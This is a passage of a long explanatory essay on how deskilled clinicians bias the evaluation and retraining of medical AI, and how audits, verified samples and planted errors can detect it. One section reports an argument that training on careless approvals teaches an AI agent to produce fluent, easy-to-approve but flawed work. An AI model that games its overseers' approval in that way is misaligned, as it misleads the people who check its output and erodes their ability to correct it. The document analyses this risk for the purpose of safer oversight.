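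*Latent class models* extend this idea to readers who also raise false alarms. They treat the true answer as hidden and estimate the error rates that best fit the readings. They usually assume that readers' errors are independent because there isn't enough data to estimate correlations as well. Three readers who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven separate numbers. The seven unknowns are how common the condition is and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. Any correlation between readers' errors would add an eighth unknown.

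If all the readers tend to make the same errors, the method will usually count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Having more readers allows for more complicated models. But *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with up to ten tests it is typically very difficult to tell from the data which of two forms of dependence is correct, even though they give substantially different estimates of accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several correction methods and found that all performed poorly in scenarios where the test's errors were related to the reference standard's.

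These methods can still be worth using. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. But the improvement may be small for panels with strongly shared errors. In Kohli's study, established methods of weighting the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

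### Correcting the score with verified cases

As with tumours that nobody suspected, the correction that works is to verify a random sample independently, this time drawn from all the cases. On its own, a small verified set gives an imprecise score, while a large set of labels gives a biased one. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains. The small set measures the systematic error in the large one, and the developer then removes it:

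corrected average = average label over all cases + average of (truth − label) over the verified cases

Suppose the developer verifies a random 2,000 of the 20,000 cases. She can expect to find 16 real lesions that the deskilled labeler left unmarked, 4 of which the model found. The full set is ten times larger, so she adds 160 lesions to the labeler's 840 and 40 detections to the model's 760. The corrected sensitivity is 800/1,000, or 80%.

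Correcting the score can change the decision about which version to release. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a synthetic-data example in which an AI judge's scores showed no measurable difference between two versions of a system. Correcting the scores with 15 randomly chosen, human-labelled items per version showed that the new version was better.

That paper treats careful human labels as the truth and the AI judge as the source of bias. When the labelers are deskilled, their own labels are biased, and the correct labels have to come from pathology, follow-up or experts who have passed a test, taken without AI, on the cases the model misses. If the verifying experts shared the blind spot, they would recognise the 4 lesions that the model found but not the other 12, and the "corrected" score would be 90.9%.

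Verification takes a lot of work because it has to include many cases with nothing wrong. In the example, 2,000 verified cases give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 6,200 cases, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lesions that both missed, and the sample contains only about a dozen of them. Without the existing labels, the developer would need about twice as many verified cases for the same precision. Better statistical methods may not reduce the work much further. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it scores, no correction can cut the number of verified cases needed by more than half.

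The independent check may also require equipment that a clinic doesn't have. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend verifying only a subsample of dental x-rays, partly because the populations with the most disease are the least likely to have three-dimensional scanners. Only six of the 44 dental AI studies they examined tested detection against an independent reference standard.

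## Retraining on expert labels: when errors build up and when they do not

Verifying a random sample can correct a test score, but the next model still learns from the uncorrected labels. If labelers leave out lesions that the current model misses, the next version may learn to miss them too. People who work with that version may then leave out a few more, and these omissions may build up with each update. But labelers could catch enough of each version's misses to make the next one better. No known study has retrained a model on labels from people whose skill had measurably declined, so most of the evidence comes from calculations and simulations.

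### What happens over several rounds

The following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs. Suppose a model finds a share s of all lesions. Labelers see its output, keep everything it found and add a share h of the lesions it missed, so their labels cover s + h(1 − s) of all lesions. The next model learns to find a share c of what they labelled. Its true sensitivity is:

s′ = c[s + h(1 − s)]

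If the developer keeps repeating this, sensitivity settles at the level where s′ equals s:

s = ch ÷ (1 − c + ch)

The table starts from a model that finds 80% of lesions and sets c at 95%.

| Share of misses that labelers add (h) | After 1 retraining | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually | Measured against the assisted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 95% |
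| 5% | 77% | 67% | 60% | 49% | 95% |

The last column is the same in every row because the test labels come from the same process as the training labels, and each new model finds 95% of whatever that process marks. A developer with no other reference standard couldn't tell the model that finds 92% of lesions from the one that finds 49%.

Labelers can be quite poor at catching misses before the model gets worse. The deskilled labeler in the earlier lesion example, who caught 40% of the model's misses, would raise its sensitivity from 80% to 88% over time, even though her labels inflate its test score. For the model to hold its level, labelers have to catch at least this share of its misses:

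h = s(1 − c) ÷ [c(1 − s)]

That is 21% for a model that finds 80% of lesions and 47% for one that finds 90%. The better the model, the larger the share of its misses that people have to catch, and those misses are probably harder to spot.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Neither the model nor the labelers mark anything that isn't a lesion.
- Labelers keep every lesion the model finds.
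- The shares h and c stay constant and are the same for every kind of lesion.
- Each model learns only from the latest round of labels.
- A model's sensitivity is proportional to the share of lesions labelled, so it gains nothing from lesions that nobody marked.
- The mix of patients and lesions doesn't change.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. A real model may find a type of lesion that labelers often overlook, because it resembles others that they marked. Developers also rarely throw away all their old data. But keeping h constant is optimistic if labelers continue to lose skill.

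### Simulated doctors who follow the model

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a case where a wrong prediction is self-fulfilling. A model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die, the doctor believes it and switches to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the record, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

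The researchers simulated the doctors and used 31,269 records from a hospital's intensive-care patients between 1996 and 2019. Whenever the model raised a false alarm and the simulated doctor followed it, they changed the patient's label from survival to death. If the simulated doctors always followed the model, its false-alarm rate kept rising with each update. A model retrained every year did much better than one never updated after 1997 when this feedback was absent, but did worse when it was present.

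AUROC, the usual summary statistic, could miss the damage because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. In one experiment, it stayed stable while the false-alarm rate kept rising. Adam and colleagues suggest a different warning sign, a significant rise after launch in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. For a lesion detector, this would be a rise in measured sensitivity, which the company might otherwise report as an improvement.

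The results depended heavily on how often the simulated doctors followed the model, but little on their own false-alarm rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%. The simulation set the two separately, but in practice a doctor who is less able to judge a case may defer more often, so the results may not mean that deference matters more than lost skill. The simulation also allowed only false alarms to change the labels, so it provides little evidence about overlooked lesions.

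The researchers also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as it got worse. That slowed the damage for one type of model but not for another. The simulated doctors based their trust on the model's error rate on the original, uncorrupted data, a figure real doctors do not have.

In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. They used the hospital records and two other datasets, on income and credit risk. When many labels were wrong, complex models deteriorated faster than simple ones because they learned the errors better. A silent trial before launch can't reveal this problem, since nobody acts on the predictions.

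A result from the second study suggests that it matters which errors people correct. One model had a 20% false-alarm rate, and a random half of its errors were corrected. It deteriorated less than a model tuned to a 10% rate with no corrections, although both began with about the same number of wrong labels. The random corrections included errors the model was confident about, while tuning removed only borderline ones. Experts who can still catch borderline errors, but not those the model is confident about, may therefore help less than their overall correction rate suggests.

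Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe repeated retraining more generally. They associate feedback loops with people who use a system's predictions often and follow them closely. In one outcome they derive, the gap between the model's predictions and the recorded answers shrinks towards zero. The model looks almost perfect because the records increasingly consist of its own predictions. Their experiments used two synthetic datasets.

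Feedback can also make a prediction false, as when a surgeon heeds a warning and prevents the complication. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this a self-negating loop. A new model trained on the resulting records may learn that high-risk patients are safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns of this kind of miscalibration when a new score replaces one that was already guiding treatment. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests removing, before retraining, outcomes that the deployed model may have influenced. These errors can arise without any loss of skill, so a drop in performance after retraining is not by itself evidence of deskilling.

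### Models trained on machine-written reports

*Model collapse* is the loss of rarer data when each new model learns from the previous one's output, as in the experiments by He and colleagues. Those experiments are an extreme case because nobody corrected anything between rounds. That makes h zero in the formula above, so sensitivity eventually falls to zero for any c below 100%.

The first model in the main text experiment was trained on 216,307 real chest x-ray reports. It then generated the training reports for the next model, and so on for four generations. The reports' vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample that the researchers checked. Each generation started from the same general-purpose language model, so the decline came from the data and not from prolonged training.

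A second experiment is closer to the situation in a radiology department, because the models saw 9,781 real chest x-rays throughout and only the reports they learned from were machine-written. The share of reports that declared "no acute findings" despite confirmed disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Real images were evidently not enough to keep the models accurate when their reports were wrong. The figures for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, are harder to interpret, because the paper reports both that detection fell from 82% to 30% and that the models came to report the condition in 95.2% of images.

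Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries from successive generations until each was clinically acceptable. They had to rewrite 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and 87.6% from the third and fourth generations. They could still recognise bad text, at least when asked to edit it carefully. But their corrections never went back into training, so the study can't show how much correction would have prevented the collapse.

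### Training on approvals

Mitchell and colleagues argue that feedback from tired or deskilled overseers could preserve a model's mistakes and also teach an AI agent to produce work that people find easy to approve. An alert overseer might question an agent's plan, but one who has lost track of what the agent is doing might accept any fluent explanation. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These are easier to skim, so the next overseer scrutinises them even less.

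This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval instead of whether the work was correct. Mitchell and colleagues make this case by argument and do not measure the whole loop. They cite studies of its parts, including evidence that people prefer and trust AI systems that agree with them too readily. The strength of the effect in commercial products would depend on how much developers rely on approvals in training.

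If they are right, h would fall from one version to the next. Suppose it starts at 60% and halves after every retraining. The model's true sensitivity would first rise from 80% to 87%, and would not drop below 80% until the fifth retraining. A developer who checked the first few updates carefully might reasonably conclude there was no problem.

One objection is that users will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as it carries them out. Another objection is that users can give bad work a low rating. That works when they can see that the work is bad, but not when, for example, nobody has noticed that a contract clause is missing.

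Mitchell and colleagues accept that preference-based training can be useful if developers check approvals against an independent measure of quality. For code, a developer might count an approval as a success only if the change is still in use a month later and has not needed repair. This would remove some careless approvals from the training signal, but not those whose errors take more than a month to appear.

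### Keeping the original labels

A strong objection to these scenarios is that developers don't have to replace their old data. In the 2020 simulation, the false-alarm rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest records, and most slowly when updates also included all earlier records and the original training data. Retraining only on the past year's records, which earlier research had recommended because it adapts quickly to change, was among the worst options.

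The 2022 study by Adam and colleagues compared two ways of updating a model on the income data. One kept all records, and the other used a sliding window that dropped the oldest records as new ones arrived. With the sliding window, frequent updates made the damage significantly worse. When all records were kept, there was no significant difference between frequent and infrequent updates. Correct old labels dilute the wrong new ones, and each version of the model influences only the records that arrive while it is in use.

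In the lesion calculation, keeping old labels also helps. Suppose the original, unassisted labels covered 84% of lesions, each round adds an equal number of new cases, and labelers add only 5% of the model's misses. If the developer keeps all the labels, the model still finds 74% of lesions after ten retrainings, compared with 60% if each round replaces the last. The decline continues because the original labels make up a shrinking share of the total, but it becomes very slow, and the model still finds 69% after a hundred retrainings. If the developer instead gives the original labels a fixed weight of one quarter in every update, and the latest round the rest, sensitivity settles at 73%.

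Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a limit on how far such a process can drift. In their setting, the dataset keeps growing. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. They track an average property of the labels, such as how often a photo tagger calls a female doctor a nurse. If a single round of training shifts that property by at most δ, then the total shift never exceeds:

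(m + k) ÷ m × δ

New independent labels from people put a fixed limit on the drift. If people supply half of the new labels, the limit is 2δ, however many rounds follow. If they supply one in ten, it is 10δ. If they supply none, there is no fixed limit, but under the more detailed formula the bound grows slowly when old data stay in the set. If each round adds as much data as the original dataset held, the bound is about 3δ after ten rounds and 5δ after a hundred.

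A small δ requires what Taori and Hashimoto call *consistent calibration*, meaning that the model's answers have nearly the same average bias as its training data. Suppose a dataset contains photos of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the images to tell them apart. If a model always gives the most likely answer, it labels them all as nurses, and the new data contains no doctors. Answering "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would preserve the balance.

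They tested this on three tasks. Feedback remained stable in a simple image-classification task but significantly amplified gender bias when models labelled people's roles in photos. In text generation, toxicity and repetition increased, though much less when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most likely sequence. In the image-classification task, retraining improved overall accuracy while increasing bias, so a better average score doesn't rule out increased bias.

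The same thing could happen with ambiguous shadows on a scan. If one in three is a tumour, the most likely label for each is "harmless", and a model that always chooses the most likely label will mark every one of those tumours as harmless in the next training set. Assigning labels at random, with a one in three chance of "tumour", would keep about the right number of tumours but assign many of them to the wrong patients. A developer can avoid both problems by storing the model's probability of one in three, but still needs a biopsy or a skilled reader to learn which shadows are tumours.

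The bound also depends on people labelling independently of the model. If a radiologist approves nearly everything the AI suggests, most of her labels should count among the k model-made examples, even though the database lists her as their author. A developer who counts them in m instead will expect much less drift than the formula allows.

He et al. tested mixing real and synthetic reports. After four generations without real data, a small language model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting real clinical text, was 39 times its starting value. Perplexity was 211.5 with no real reports, 8.2 when they made up a quarter of the training data, and 6.2 at three quarters, so most of the improvement came from the first quarter. Increasing the number of synthetic reports from 5,000 to 25,000 raised perplexity to 346.6.

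Real data did less for the variety of the models' reports. With a quarter real data, the fourth generation used only 43 different words, or 93 when the researchers also filtered the synthetic reports. A model can apparently keep its ability to process normal clinical language and still write very repetitive reports. He et al. conclude that developers may need at least 50–75% real data, although they note the right share probably varies between tasks.

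### Why filtering is harder than it sounds

A developer could also try to find and remove the bad labels. In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues tested three methods for finding them. On the income data, all three found randomly wrong labels better than chance but were worse at finding wrong labels caused by the model's own errors. On the credit data, none of them found labels of the second kind better than chance. These are harder to find because they fit the pattern the model has already learned, whereas random errors conflict with similar cases.

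A cruder method, dropping every new case that the model had flagged as positive, worked best on the hospital records. In the simulation, only those cases could have wrong labels. The method would not work for overlooked lesions, because their wrong labels are among the cases that the model cleared. Dropping those cases instead would remove nearly all the new data in screening.

He and colleagues used a filter that kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones, so they needed trustworthy real reports for comparison. If labelers had overlooked the same lesions in those real reports, the filter would probably have accepted synthetic reports that omitted them too.

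Data from other hospitals may be more useful, provided the labellers worked without AI or used a product with different weaknesses. If most hospitals buy the same product, data from more of them won't add much independent judgment. A developer would have to ask which AI systems each hospital used and when, as well as where the data came from.

### What old labels don't cover

Old labels become less useful as medicine changes. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that clinical models can degrade substantially when their training data no longer reflect current patients, environments or behaviour, but that updating the models may introduce new risks. A developer who relies only on labels from before AI would avoid the feedback problem, but the model would gradually go out of date.

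Some changes are fairly easy to handle. The hospital in the 2020 simulation changed its electronic record system in 2008, and earlier researchers had seen model performance drop sharply after the change. Adam and colleagues did not see this drop because they had matched the old system's measurements to the new one's. People who understood both systems could make the old data usable again.

Matching old and new records can't supply findings that the old records never contained. A sharper endoscope may reveal flat lesions that were invisible in older videos, and a new disease has no old labels. In those cases, keeping the archive does not help, and the model's performance depends on how many of its misses today's labelers catch.

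One advantage of the first labels for a new disease is that labelers can't copy a correct answer from a model, because no model has learned to detect the disease yet. But an existing product may mark the scans as normal, and doctors who are used to trusting it may agree. Hospitals would do well to save the readings doctors make before seeing that output, because such readings become scarce once developers release a detector for the disease.

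Changing standards cause a less visible problem, because a label that was correct when it was assigned can be wrong under current rules. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, notes that Germany updates its diagnostic codes every year, and that a system trained on one year's codes may misread the next year's. He proposes storing the version of the coding system with every record and holding back codes that have no clear equivalent in the new version. Experts would then have to relabel those cases, which requires understanding the new definition well enough to apply it without AI.

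Labels made before AI was in use can also be wrong. Stummer gives the example of a German doctor who sees a patient with borderline blood pressure and records essential hypertension, because it is the closest available code and justifies billing for the monitoring visit. A model trained on thousands of such records will overstate how common hypertension is. Old labels are therefore valuable mainly because their errors don't depend on the current model, and they still need checking before they are used as a reference standard.

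### Tagging AI-influenced records

Developers need a record of which labels were made with AI assistance to keep them separate from original ones. He et al. call for permanent tags on AI-generated content in health records and a minimum share of verified human-written data in retraining. Stummer describes how a hospital might do this. When a doctor accepts an AI suggestion into the record, the software stores the model's version, its confidence and whether the doctor changed the suggestion. It then calculates the share of AI-influenced records in each proposed training set. If that share exceeds a threshold, automatic retraining stops until someone investigates.

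Stummer suggests 15% as a starting point, to be adjusted with experience. Neither the threshold nor the system has been tested, and he knows of no hospital that uses such a system. The threshold may be impractical where AI is routine, because if every radiologist in a hospital reads with AI, all new labels are AI-influenced and automatic retraining would never restart. The share of AI-influenced labels also doesn't indicate how much harm to expect. In the lesion calculation, every label is assisted in all three rows of the table, yet the model improves in one and loses much of its sensitivity in another. Tags would be more useful combined with an estimate of how many of the model's misses the labelers catch.

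Some of the difficulties with tagging are technical. Record systems may not expose the information that a tag needs, and text could lose its tag when a doctor copies it from one note to another. Stummer also warns that clinicians may see tagging as surveillance of their judgment. If managers used the tags to count how often each doctor overrides the AI, some doctors might distort the data by changing suggestions just to look attentive, or accepting them to avoid questions. A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping the tags out of performance reviews.

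A tag also records only whether AI contributed to that entry. It misses errors that a labeler learned from an AI product and repeats when working without it, so the developer still needs the record of each labeler's past exposure to AI.

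## Finding the errors that nobody reports

Even a complete record of which labels AI influenced doesn't show which of those labels are wrong. Once a product is in use, developers learn about its errors mainly from the people who correct them. If those people lose skill, they may correct fewer errors even though the product makes just as many.

### Why fewer corrections can be bad news

Suppose an AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes a year. Clinicians corrected 400 of them last year and 200 this year. The number of corrections depends on the number of notes (N), the share with an error (e) and the share of those errors that clinicians catch (c):

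corrections = N × e × c

The developer knows only N and the number of corrections, so at least two explanations fit this year's figure:

| | Notes with an error | Share caught | Corrections | Errors left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 500 (5%) | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| This year, if the scribe improved | 250 (2.5%) | 80% | 200 | 50 |
| This year, if the clinicians slipped | 500 (5%) | 40% | 200 | 300 |

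Corrections halve either way, but the errors left in the record either halve or triple.

Some proposals for monitoring AI can miss errors that clinicians fail to notice. Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues (2020), in *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML*, suggested comparing a product's output with the reports that radiologists already dictate. This takes radiologists almost no extra time, and Benjamin and colleagues, who worked for the equipment maker Philips, expected it to reveal when a model was getting worse. It could do so if the radiologists' own judgment held steady, but in this design they see the AI's results while reading. Their reports are therefore assisted labels, and the AI looks more accurate when radiologists defer to it more often. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, recommends recording disagreements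 between clinicians and AI for quality review, which is useful but misses the errors on which they agree.

Corrections can also fall for reasons unrelated to clinicians' skill or the AI's quality. Clinicians may stop reporting mistakes because the form takes too long, or this year's patients may be simpler to document. A developer therefore has to measure c separately before treating a fall as a sign of improvement.

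### What a sign-off certifies

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, that hospitals should not take a clinician's approval as evidence that an AI output is correct. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision not to take a biopsy, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

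Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that requiring a clinician's approval shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The requirement assumes that doctors can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems whose workings they can't inspect. The paper's example also suggests that even skilled doctors may correct the AI less often than they should, because overriding it takes more work than accepting its answer and may carry more legal risk.

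In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warned that clinicians could be held legally liable for errors they have little control over. Many researchers still hold the clinician responsible. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found thirteen papers that took this position and two that pointed out how much vendors, developers and workflow designers now influence the decision.

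Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* notes that manufacturers often don't specify whether clinicians should rely on an output or first evaluate the case independently. The sign-off is a second opinion only if the clinician evaluated the case independently. As with the unchanged electrocardiogram drafts, the record doesn't show whether that happened.

The best reply to Toro-Tobon and colleagues is that oversight can work under the right conditions, and doctors with AI often do better than doctors without it. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟* reports that sensitivity in the MASAI breast-screening trial was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, at similar specificity.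 Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone.

This is a good argument for letting clinicians and AI work together, but it doesn't show that a clinician's sign-off certifies that an output is correct. The MASAI comparison measures how well screening worked with and without AI, not how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. In the 52 studies, fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. None of the four conditions requires that the doctor still be able to do the task unaided. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* comes closer by requiring that the clinician be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable.

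The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and their co-authors raise the opposite objection. They expect doctors to lose skill while AI improves, so keeping a human in the loop may make results worse, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone has outperformed people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though those tasks don't cover the breadth of clinical practice and many participants had never used such a system. If they are right, a doctor's approval is even weaker evidence that an output is correct, and somebody would still have to find the errors that the AI makes alone.

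### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to:

- watch for anomalies and interpret the system's output;
- stay alert to automation bias and overreliance;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, and intervene in the system's operation.

They add that such rules say little about whether an overseer can realistically do all this at each decision.

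These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Broadly, the earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

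*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a count of sign-offs doesn't show that a hospital's oversight is effective. The paper also warns of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the means to do it. In its radiology example, a senior radiologist audits the decisions of colleagues who use AI. This adds a second layer of protection, but she may have used the same product for just as long as they have. The hospital therefore needs to estimate how many errors she misses, as well as count the ones she finds.

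### Re-reading approved cases at random

The most direct way to look for unreported errors is to re-read a random sample of the outputs that people approved. Suppose a reviewer re-reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of approved outputs contained an error, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

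That calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If she recognises only a share d of them, the upper limit after n clean re-reads is approximately:

highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ (n × d)

With 300 re-reads, the limit is 2% if the reviewer sees half of the errors. If she sees one in twenty, the limit is 20%, which is too high to be useful.

This sample can help decide between the two explanations for the scribe's 200 corrections. If the scribe improved, the 9,800 uncorrected notes contain 50 errors, and a reviewer who recognises every error can expect to find one or two in 300 notes. If the clinicians got worse at catching errors, the uncorrected notes contain 300, and she can expect to find about nine. In the second case, a reviewer who recognises half the errors would still find four or five, but one who recognises only one in twenty would more often than not find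 none, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the scribe had improved.

In some products, a person looks at the output only during the audit. Hardian Health, a consultancy, describes a tool made by one of its clients, Oxipit, that reports normal chest x-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' worklists. A person regularly audits a sample. If such a tool cleared 100,000 x-rays a year, re-reading 300 and finding no errors would be compatible with nearly 1,000 wrong reports. Lowering that number to 100 would require re-reading 3,000 without finding an error, with a reviewer who recognises every error.

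A hospital can't review samples of that size for everything. *Balancing Innovation and Control* suggests making human oversight proportionate to the potential harm to patients, and hospitals could set the size of an audit in the same way. Reviewers can also focus on high-risk cases, but Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing those separately. Mixing them with the random sample would distort the estimated error rate.

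Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend that auditors not see the verdict they are checking. For the scribe, this would mean hiding the clinician's approval. It would also help to mix in the original versions of some notes that clinicians had corrected, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague approved every note will probably expect to find no errors.

The reviewer should record what is wrong, not just whether something is wrong. In a study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, when clinicians and an AI judge agreed that an answer was incomplete, they rarely named the same omission. Two people might likewise reject the same note, one for a wrong dose and the other for a missing allergy. If the hospital recorded only the verdicts, it would count this as agreement and might fix only one of the problems.

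### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

A developer can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by inserting known errors into the material she reviews. Suppose the developer plants 100 errors in the scribe's notes and clinicians catch 40. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 200 corrections imply 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 real errors, of which 300 remain in the record. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 30% and 50%, which puts the estimated total between 400 and about 670. That range still rules out the more comfortable explanation, in which there were only 250 errors.

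The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the planted errors are as hard to see as the real ones. If clinicians catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the developer will estimate that 50 errors remain when there are 300. This is likely if the planted errors are changed numbers or swaps of left and right, while many of the real errors are omissions.

Someone also has to think of an error before planting it. A team that has forgotten to look for flat polyps will probably not put any in the test, so its reviewers may get an excellent score. The developer can reduce this problem by collecting real errors from sources that don't depend on the team, such as pathology results, patient complaints, incidents at other hospitals and known failures of older models. The developer can also delete facts at random from notes that were checked against the transcript, which can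 produce omissions that nobody had to think of.

Errors planted in live care could harm patients, so the software has to intercept each one before anyone acts on it, even if the clinician approves it. Planting errors in copies of old notes is safer, but clinicians may realise they are being tested and read more carefully than usual. A compromise is to hide a few errors in work that is already waiting for a second review and can't yet affect a patient.

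Planting errors also makes random re-reading more informative, because the share of planted errors a reviewer catches is an estimate of d, the chance that the reviewer notices an error. If a reviewer catches half of the planted errors and then finds no errors in 300 approved notes, the hospital can report an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate, at least for the kinds of error it planted.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

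The overlap calculation for the model and the labeler also works for two reviewers, so a hospital can estimate the number of unreported errors without planting any. Suppose two people independently re-read the same 2,000 approved notes. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second reviewer therefore found half of the errors known from the first. If she finds half of all errors, her 30 imply a total of 60:

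estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Because of chance alone, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

As with the deskilled labeler, shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there really are 60 errors, and the reviewers still find 40 and 30, but now 28 are the same:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 28 ≈ 43

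The reviewers have found 42 different errors, and 18 remain. But the estimated total is only 43, so the search looks almost complete. A hospital that saw only the overlap between the reviewers' findings might praise them for their consistency.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on medication and the other on symptoms, they may both find only 12 of the same errors, and the formula gives 100. For reviewers with similar training and experience of the same product, though, the more likely problem is that both miss the same errors, so it's safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

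Planted errors can help show whether reviewers miss the same errors. In this example, the first reviewer finds two thirds of the errors and the second finds half. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 17 of 100 planted errors, compared with 30 under the larger overlap. If the result were close to 30, the hospital would have reason not to trust its estimate of 43. This works only for the kinds of error that someone planted.

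Adding a reviewer with a different background may help more than adding another with the same one. A nurse who takes calls from patients after they go home may notice missing instructions that two doctors overlook. She may also miss errors that the doctors would see, so the hospital should have her review alongside them, not replace them.

### Faults in tests that experts had approved

Deskilling is only one possible explanation when an audit finds many errors in labels that experts approved. In 2026, two audits found a surprising number of faults in well-known tests for AI models, in material that experts had made or checked.

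SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. For each task, a model gets a description of a problem in an open-source program and has to fix it. Automated tests check whether the fix works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company created the set in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three independently checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500.

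For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for something that the description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

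The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a model struggled with. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the full set of 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, where the opposite fault, a test that accepts wrong code, would be more likely to go unnoticed. A hospital that reviews only disagreements leaves the same gap.

AI therefore showed people where to look, and they decided whether a task was faulty. OpenAI used another model, GPT-5, to investigate a separate problem, whether models had seen the tasks during training. An earlier clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. The model had apparently learned during training when the real program introduced that parameter. Unexpectedly correct answers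 can therefore be worth investigating too.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since faulty tests make its models' failures look less serious. But it had created the test it was criticising, and it published specific examples that others can check. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks were also broken.

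The second audit concerned FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI, its publisher, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before correcting the scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

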